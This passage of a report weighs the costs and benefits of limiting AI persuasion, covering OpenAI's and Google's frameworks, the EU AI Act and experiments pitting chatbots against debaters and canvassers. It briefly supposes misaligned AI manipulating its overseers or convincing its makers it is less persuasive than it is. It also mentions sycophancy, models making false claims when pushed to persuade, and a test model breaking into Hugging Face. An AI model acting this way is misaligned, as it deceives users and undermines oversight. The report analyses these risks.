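# Whether limiting AI persuasion is worth its cost

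## What a limit on AI persuasion is and which limits exist

A limit on AI persuasion is any measure by a developer or a government that makes an AI system less able to persuade people, less likely to try, or less free to do so. Persuading someone here means changing what they believe, want or do by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. In text conversations, AI chatbots are now better at this than expert human persuaders. Some researchers, legislators and developers want to limit this ability, while others expect limits to do more harm than good.

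A developer who trained a model to be bad at persuasion would hinder honest and dishonest users alike. Suppose a nurse is about to see a mother who has read that the measles vaccine causes autism, and she asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot works out which worry probably lies behind the mother's question, finds the relevant studies, drafts an answer that isn't condescending, and anticipates her next objection. A man who sells apricot-kernel extract as a cancer cure can use the same skill on a frightened patient, by identifying the patient's worry, offering something that looks like evidence, and patiently answering each objection.

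### Persuasion, manipulation and explanation

The nurse and the salesman are both persuading. Manipulation is narrower than persuasion, because it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, not by giving them reasons they can check. Explanation overlaps with persuasion. Someone who explains how a vaccine trial works may only want the listener to understand it, but a clear account of good evidence usually moves people towards what the evidence supports. So a model that could no longer change anyone's opinion could not explain much either.

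In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026), writing for Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, distinguishes beneficial or rational persuasion from harmful manipulation. Beneficial persuasion uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, as when an AI model gives a person facts and they make a well-informed decision about their health. Harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, as when a model uses fear to press someone into an ill-informed health decision.

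Each of these definitions combines a test of method (evidence, or an exploited weakness) with a test of result (a choice that serves the person, or one that hurts them). A message can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a father tells a chatbot that he keeps putting off his daughter's measles vaccination, and mentions that he has dreaded hospitals since he was a boy. The chatbot chooses to tell him a true story about a child who spent weeks in intensive care with measles, and leaves out the small risk that the vaccine causes a seizure with fever. Every sentence is accurate, the father can check the story, and the vaccination is very likely good for his daughter, but the chatbot has also exploited his fear of hospitals.

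Many paediatricians would do the same and consider it good practice. A rule about methods would probably prohibit this conversation, while a rule about results would allow it but require somebody to decide what is in the father's interest. That decision is manageable for measles and much harder for a vote. AI can also influence people without anyone intending it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy, can strengthen a user's false belief.

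### How studies measure persuasive effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion with an experiment on volunteers. Each participant reads a statement, for example that schools should admit only vaccinated children, and marks their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenters then divide the participants at random. One group talks for a few minutes with an AI system that has instructions to argue for the statement. The other, the control group, has a neutral conversation about something else. Afterwards everyone marks the scale again. If the two groups started level, and the first ends at an average of 61 while the control group ends at 53, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

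The control group matters because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as thinking again, getting bored, or guessing what the experimenter wants. Random assignment spreads those causes evenly over both groups, so the difference between their averages is due to the AI system.

An effect of 8 points is an average change on the scale, and it does not mean that the system converted 8 per cent of the participants. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one participant in ten may have moved by 80 while the rest did not move. These two outcomes could have very different consequences for an election or a fraud. The average also does not show whether participants will act on their answers or still agree with them a month later.

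Comparing an AI system with a neutral chat measures how much the system changes people's opinions, but not how much it adds to the influence of the leaflets, salesmen and campaigners they would have met anyway. A limit on AI persuasion can prevent only that added influence.

King's team at Google DeepMind went beyond the standard design in nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without such instructions. Afterwards, they recorded attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. The finance studies used simulated investment decisions, and the health studies tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. The models were least effective at harmful manipulation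 on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another.

If that second result holds up, no single figure describes how persuasive a model is. A developer who tests a model on politics and then sets a threshold for all subjects may misjudge how persuasive the model is on the others.

King also separates efficacy (whether the model changed minds) from propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics). The researchers counted these tactics in the transcripts and found that the models used them most when told to. The distinction is useful because the percentage-point figure does not measure honesty. A lie and a sound argument that each move people by 8 points get the same score, so anyone who wants to restrict only manipulation needs a second measurement. King warns that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

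### The forms a limit can take

Developers and governments can use at least seven kinds of measures to limit AI persuasion. The later comparison of narrower limits covers how well each one works.

- Training the skill out. A developer changes a model's post-training, the training after it has learned to predict text, so that it argues less effectively for any position. This reaches every user, the nurse as much as the salesman.
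- Refusing certain requests. The model keeps its skill but declines particular jobs, such as writing testimonials from patients who do not exist.
- Usage rules. The developer forbids customers to use the model for some purposes, political campaigning for instance, and closes the accounts of those who do it anyway.
- Truth constraints. An instruction or a training method lets the model argue for a position using only accurate claims.
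- Caps on length and speed. The developer reduces throughput, which is how much text and how many claims a persuader delivers in a given time.
- Disclosure. People learn that they are talking to an AI system, or who is paying for its arguments.
- Restricted access. Only customers whom the developer has vetted can use the most persuasive model.

Several of these limits depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and can retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in.

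### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger that could keep a model from being released. It was one of the risk categories in the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI published in December 2023 for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. A model was rated "Critical", the highest level, if it could produce content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act against their "natural interest". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under those rules, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk.

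Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, does not include persuasion among the capabilities OpenAI tracks. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm. Tests must be able to measure capabilities that closely track that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure can put it right.

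OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions at the level of society. The company pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, lists what would cover persuasion in place of the framework: the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In terms of the list above, OpenAI gave up a possible limit on releasing the capability and kept limits on its use, which fits a remark in the framework's change log that "reducing risk generally does not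 require reducing capability".

OpenAI did not spell out which criterion persuasion fails. It could fail on severity, because a stolen election may be a disaster without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It could fail on being net new, because propagandists and con artists were already at work in 2021, unless AI does their work at a scale or price they could not reach. It could also fail because a society can correct a false belief later.

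The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz favours the last reading in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he could find no other technical ground for the exclusion. He grants that the criterion is sensible in purpose, since harms that people can repair as they arise deserve less advance preparation. But he objects that persuasion may stop people from repairing the harm. People whom a system has persuaded will not want to undo what it did, and a system at the old Critical level could presumably convince its makers that it was nowhere near that level. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI can deal with milder persuasion risks elsewhere in the company. He wants the company to test for extreme persuasion before it arrives, and he thinks no response from society could cope with it.

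Other critics worried about more immediate harms. Goldman and Kahn quote Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who said the downgrade ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or under authoritarian rule. Oren Etzioni, founder of a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. But an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and more amorphous than the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon.

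His point about testing is weaker now, because a year later King's team released the materials for an experiment that any laboratory can repeat. But nobody has shown that a shift measured in such an experiment corresponds to harm on the scale that OpenAI's definition requires, so the measurability criterion remains a fair objection to tracking persuasion in this framework. Mowshowitz's argument is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion but a weaker reason to restrict the models people use now, because it concerns a persuader much stronger than any that the April 2025 decision had to deal with.

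OpenAI still studies persuasion as one step in something like a cyberattack. It studies, but does not formally track, "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. Its definition includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information.

The April 2025 text still appears to be in force, though perhaps not for long. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two computer security events led to the rewrite. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, had come close to the critical threshold for cyber capability. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on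 1 September that Astra had met that threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI now relies more on its Model Spec to limit persuasion. An earlier version prohibited facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, and neither customers nor users could override that rule (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set a broader red line, promising not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also conceded that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes. OpenAI introduced a later version on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged.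 None of these rules stops a model from arguing well for an honest cause, but the restriction on campaigning and lobbying does affect honest advocates, because it applies according to the purpose of the work, whether or not the claims are true.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google, by contrast, added manipulation to its safety rules. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 2026, defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation when it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, over the course of its interactions with them, in ways that would reasonably result in additional severe harm. "Additional" means beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI, so the threshold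 itself includes a counterfactual comparison. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is young.

If a model crossed the threshold, Google would have to build safeguards before releasing it to the public, but would not have to make it less persuasive. The safeguards may include further safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts and checks on who the users are. Google would then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It may consider which other models are publicly available, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

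Thieves could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy of a model, so developers must also decide how strongly to protect its parameters. For models capable of manipulation, Google advises against security measures "with substantial costs to innovation", because harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. The level it recommends, which it calls 2+, still includes defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends the same level for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and reserves stricter security for models that speed up or automate AI research.

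Google's reasoning relies on society having time to respond. A propaganda campaign takes weeks or months to work, and in that time journalists can expose it, platforms can remove it and opponents can answer it. Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI applies here too, because these defences depend on people, whom an AI could also persuade. How much this matters depends on how persuasive the AI is. Editors, judges and rival campaigns can still do their jobs if it shifts average opinion by a few points, but they could not if it were able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and having time to respond would then help little.

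### European Union rules

The European Union has made some manipulation by AI unlawful. Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. A companion clause covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

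A chatbot that sells a false cancer cure seems to meet every condition. The chatbot that frightened the father into vaccinating his daughter does not, because it did no significant harm, so on this point the outcome decides the hard case. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy, as outside the ban. The ban is hard to apply to political persuasion. A chatbot that misleads a hundred thousand voters may do serious damage in total, but it would be hard to prove that any one changed vote caused significant harm, or that the voter would have chosen differently without the chatbot. Article 50 of the Act also requires providers, from August 2026, to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious.

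Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported, some Members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. Harmful manipulation is nevertheless one of the four risks that every signatory to the final Code must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

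OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed the Code, and Meta refused. In Europe, OpenAI therefore has to examine a risk that it removed from its own framework three months before the Code appeared. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties behind the Code since 2 August 2026. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a ceiling on how persuasive a model may be.

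### The sum to be made

A limit is worth having if the harm it would prevent, leaving out whatever would have happened anyway, is greater than the value of the good uses that would disappear. The estimate at the end of the report expresses this as a formula.

In their 2023 paper *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell point out that restrictions on what AI systems can do may reduce use by more than they reduce misuse, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They still think such restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. One of their examples, the automation of spear phishing, is close to AI persuasion. In spear phishing, a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular victim.

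Much of the disagreement over the companies' decisions concerns the first of those conditions. OpenAI holds that usage rules, investigations and work on the origin of content can be enough, and Google expects society's own defences to provide a good part of the protection. Mowshowitz thinks none of this would be enough against a very strong persuader. Few developers favour training persuasive skill out of their models because doing so fails the condition about targeting, since it would affect the nurse and the salesman alike.

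Leaving out harm that would have happened anyway shrinks the gain from a limit in two ways. First, the man with the apricot kernels may have been selling them for years by brochure and telephone, so only the extra customers the chatbot brings him count. Second, if a developer cuts him off, he may get the same result another way, such as with an open-weight model or a hired copywriter. This is called substitution. The nurse can do the same in principle, but she may have no alternative if her hospital forbids unapproved software. Substitution can therefore reduce a limit's gains more than it reduces its losses.

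Limiting AI persuasion could do more than reduce misuse. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might manipulate the people who oversee it without any human telling it to. A limit that seems unjustified as a measure against fraud alone could still be worthwhile if it made this less likely. But persuasive skill can also help with oversight. In debate, a proposed method of checking AI systems, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The method depends on the honest debater being able to convince the judge.

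## Measuring how much better AI persuades than a skilled person

How much AI adds depends on who would otherwise do the persuading. The man with the apricot kernels would do it himself, with his brochure and telephone. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that anyone judging chatbots should always ask "Compared to what?"

The simplest method compares the AI system with a neutral chat, but the measured effect then includes everything a competent human would have achieved in the same ten minutes. Comparing the system with crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, can also overstate its advantage over a skilled person. Most crowd workers have no training in persuasion and, at a flat hourly rate, little reason to try hard. A chatbot could beat them easily and still be no better than the people a political party or a fraud ring would hire.

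*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid when they succeeded, to address the lack of motivation. Volunteers took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Either Claude or another volunteer chatted with each of them and argued for an answer the experimenters had chosen, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the humans 59.9 per cent. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers but only 3.5 points for right ones, where the humans already succeeded 85 per cent of the time, leaving little room for improvement. The human persuaders were crowd workers rather than experts, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would have done against an expert.

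Each of the simple comparisons is sometimes right. Without AI, a retired man who campaigns against vaccines would write his own messages, so a crowd worker is a reasonable stand-in for him. If an AI system talks to someone whom no human would have contacted, the neutral chat is the right comparison. How often that happens depends on cost and reach. The most useful experiment therefore compares the same AI systems with persuaders ranging from amateurs to experts.

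### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The studies covered 18,978 typed conversations in which humans or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned participants to a human or an AI system as they arrived, and nobody told them which they had. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

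The human persuaders came from four groups of increasing skill. The first was 132 randomly chosen crowd workers. The second was 87 winners of a four-round tournament, in which 1,154 crowd workers competed over three weeks and roughly the best tenth qualified. The third was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The top performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000.

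Finally, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
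|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 or 14 points. For an organisation that could use coached champions, comparing AI with a neutral chat would therefore make its added effect look more than three times as large as it is, and comparing it with random laypeople would make it look twice as large.

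Coaching helped less than the table suggests it might. The debaters wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again, but their gain of 1.0 point could easily be chance. (When the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each study, its lead over the uncoached debaters came out at 6.0 points, and that is the figure to set beside 4.1.)

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two studies, and even the best human, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. The AI systems were more persuasive on all ten issues. Their lead was widest among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. Of these people, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans.

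In one condition, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limited systems had a target of 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Because models follow length instructions only loosely, the researchers reset the requested length each day. If *M* is a model's average message length so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next target is (51 − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). Halfway through, a model that had averaged 60 words would get a target of 42.

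The fourth study measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is less uncertain (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to Claude, and donors gave more.

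Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the researchers overstate this result because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. The objection is fair. AppcoUK's real campaign had raised about £36.50 per donor, and skill at persuading strangers to give that much may matter little when they are deciding what to do with less than a pound that the experimenter has just given them. Hackenburg's team also describes the donation as low-stakes.

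Most of the effect on opinions faded within months. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two studies and five months after those in the third. Among the people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer today, or a campaign in the last week before a vote, doesn't need the effect to last. But the decay is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to change what a country believes, unless repeated conversations renew the effect, which the researchers did not test.

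The paper also lists conditions that may have favoured the AI. The persuaders and participants were strangers, so the result may not apply to a doctor writing to her own patient. The participants had signed up for paid online surveys. All the conversations were typed, although canvassers normally talk to people. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also have done better than the people tested.

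The rules of the chat may matter more than any of these, given what happened when the AI had to slow down. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaign would give its staff a file of prepared paragraphs that already included the figures. If AI leads because of its throughput, such a file should close part of the gap, and the 4 to 6 points in the table somewhat overstate what AI adds for an organisation that prepares its people well.

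### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier and much larger set of experiments had already pointed to information as a reason AI persuades. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The experiments included no human persuaders. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to see which changed its persuasive effect.

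Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were the same size and differed only in their post-training.

The researchers also post-trained models themselves. They trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, had the chatbot write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models, making a small one as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

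Personalization had little effect. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics too, increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. These experiments give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring messages to each one's psychology.

Instructions made more difference. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, non-judgemental listening. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this shows only how well the models used these methods, and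 that humans might use them better.

To find out why, the researchers counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could check. Strategies that produced more of these claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models with their developers' own post-training.

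Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the later GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Accuracy dropped from 70 to 56 per cent for the version of GPT-4.5 in the second experiment. When the researchers combined every method that increased persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate.

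This does not mean that the false claims were what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes 25 claims in a few minutes starts to run out of accurate ones. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, people whose partner had made many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

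### Why a review of earlier studies found no lead

Six months before the results against expert humans appeared, the research suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 direct comparisons of AI with humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The individual results varied much more than chance would produce, with AI doing better than humans in some studies and worse in others.

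The literature search ended in May 2025, and the studies it found tested old models. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12, participants read one message, usually under 200 words, written by either a model or a person, and had no conversation.

The meta-analysis cannot show that these two features explain the result. Taken separately, neither the model nor the format made a significant difference. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed model, format and subject together, AI appeared to do much better in conversations than in single messages, but GPT-3 also appeared to do better than GPT-4. With only 12 data points to estimate so many effects, neither finding deserves much trust, and the researchers warn of overfitting.

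A team that ran nearly the same experiment twice provides better evidence about whether newer models persuade more. The first experiment, which supplied almost half of the participants in the meta-analysis, found no significant difference between an older Claude model and real campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models from four companies. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points with the models and by 13.5 with an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models gained 13.6 points and an advertisement 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers had to use an adjusted figure from their earlier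 experiment.

Something about the newer models must account for the change from the first experiment. They did have far more time to persuade people than an advertisement does, since the conversations typically ran to seven turns and an advertisement lasts a minute at most. But the older model had the same advantage in the first experiment and was only as persuasive as the advertisements.

The evidence on conversation is more mixed. In the *Science* experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. But *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that one message could do about as well as a whole dialogue at talking people out of a conspiracy theory. Each participant had first explained what they believed and why, and the model wrote its message in reply to those reasons.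 This evidence suggests that a conversation mainly gives the persuader a chance to find out what the other person thinks and enough room to answer it.

Throughput also helps explain why the older studies found a tie. A person can spend all afternoon writing a 200-word leaflet, and the model's leaflet is no longer than theirs. In a live chat, the person has a minute or two to think of an argument, remember a figure and type both. Most studies in the meta-analysis used a format closer to the leaflet, which removed the advantage that AI later turned out to have over experts.

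### Testing the throughput explanation

AI is more persuasive than skilled people in a single conversation, and the evidence suggests that this comes more from how much it can say in the time available than from better rhetoric. The strongest evidence is that when researchers slowed the AI to human speed, its lead over the best humans disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated it much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, while its ratings for making them feel understood fell only about half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI and human conversations while holding the number of claims constant, and found no clear difference in persuasive effect.

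Most of AI's advantage over an ordinary person is skill rather than throughput. Even at human speed, the AI matched coached champions, whose effect was 9.7 points, while ordinary crowd workers managed 4.7. The two figures come from different studies, so the 5-point gap is only approximate, but it suggests that even a slow, terse AI system would be about twice as persuasive as an amateur.

The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims in messages of similar length but was no more persuasive than the debaters. The debaters were probably more persuasive per claim, because they chose their claims better or said more about why they mattered.

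In Costello and colleagues' work on conspiracy theories, telling the model to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening their effect, whereas telling it to persuade without evidence or argument weakened the effect substantially. In the experiment with the debaters, the researchers who slowed the AI cut its messages by about four-fifths, which reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent. The two results are compatible because Costello's team made a smaller cut and could easily have missed a loss of 30 per cent. It had planned for enough participants to detect a halving of the effect. Both results fit the view that length helps because it leaves room for facts. Costello's team adds that humans might do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, which is another reason to wonder how the debaters would have done with a file of prepared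 material.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. The same instruction to provide information, which had worked best in the *Science* study, brought no overall gain across their models. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. When the researchers had another model rate the transcripts, conversations with more named sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others did. Opinion change was most strongly associated with urging people to do something practical, such as calling their state representative.

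The causation behind that association may run the other way, since a chatbot could be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems convinced. A rating of the evidence's prominence is also not the same measure as a count of claims. The collapse of GPT-5's effect is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. It shows that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. A developer also could not count on making a model less persuasive by reducing the number of facts in its replies.

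A rival explanation is that AI is more persuasive because it sounds more confident. Liu and colleagues analysed the language in their quiz chats and concluded that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction than the human persuaders. The researchers who compared AI with debaters did not find the same pattern. Their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans, but also fewer hedges, and controlling for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead. Conviction may still have mattered in the quiz, because a person who doesn't know the answer has little to go on except how confident the persuader seems.

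The explanation covers opinions but may not cover actions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked with AI systems that tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue worked well on opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

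The difference makes sense if changing opinions and getting signatures were separate tasks for the AI. Its effect on opinions came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while its effect on signing came mostly from people who already did and only needed prompting. Facts are useful for changing opinions. To get people to sign, it helped more to have them plan when and how they would act, or to lead them from a small commitment to a larger one, and neither technique requires writing 300 words a second.

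The donation result therefore has no tested explanation. Claude was told to give facts about what a donation achieves, so information may have played a part. But participants also rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, with the widest gap in helping them plan how to give. The researchers slowed the AI down only when it was arguing about policy, and nobody has yet run the fundraising comparison with Claude limited to a canvasser's typing speed.

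## Comparing the cost of AI with hiring human persuaders

Organisations can already hire people to persuade others, so how much persuasion a limit on AI would prevent depends partly on how much cheaper AI makes the work.

### Persuaders already for hire

Even covert persuasion has long relied on paid staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as American activists on social media around the 2016 election. According to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, prosecutors alleged that it employed hundreds of people and had more than 80 of them working on the United States in July 2016. Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) cited figures from the Russian business site RBC that put the agency's spending on its American work at $2.3 million over two years,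 mostly for staff in Russia. The wider programme, Project Lakhta, also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and other Europeans. Its 2017 budget was $12.2 million, according to an FBI figure cited in the German Marshall Fund's *Target USA*.

Much more money is spent on legal persuasion. Spending on the 2025 race for one Wisconsin Supreme Court seat exceeded $114.2 million, as Sandler reported for Wisconsin Watch. On the conservative side, Elon Musk's America PAC had spent $4.3 million on canvassing alone by a week before the vote, according to Fortune (2025). On the liberal side, the Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) counted more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations, at doors and by phone, out of 661,330 attempts. Lobbyists cost more per hour. The Wisconsin Farm Bureau Federation reported spending $608,246 on 2,827 hours of lobbying, or about $215 an hour, according to figures published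 by The Badger Project (2026).

### The cost of writing

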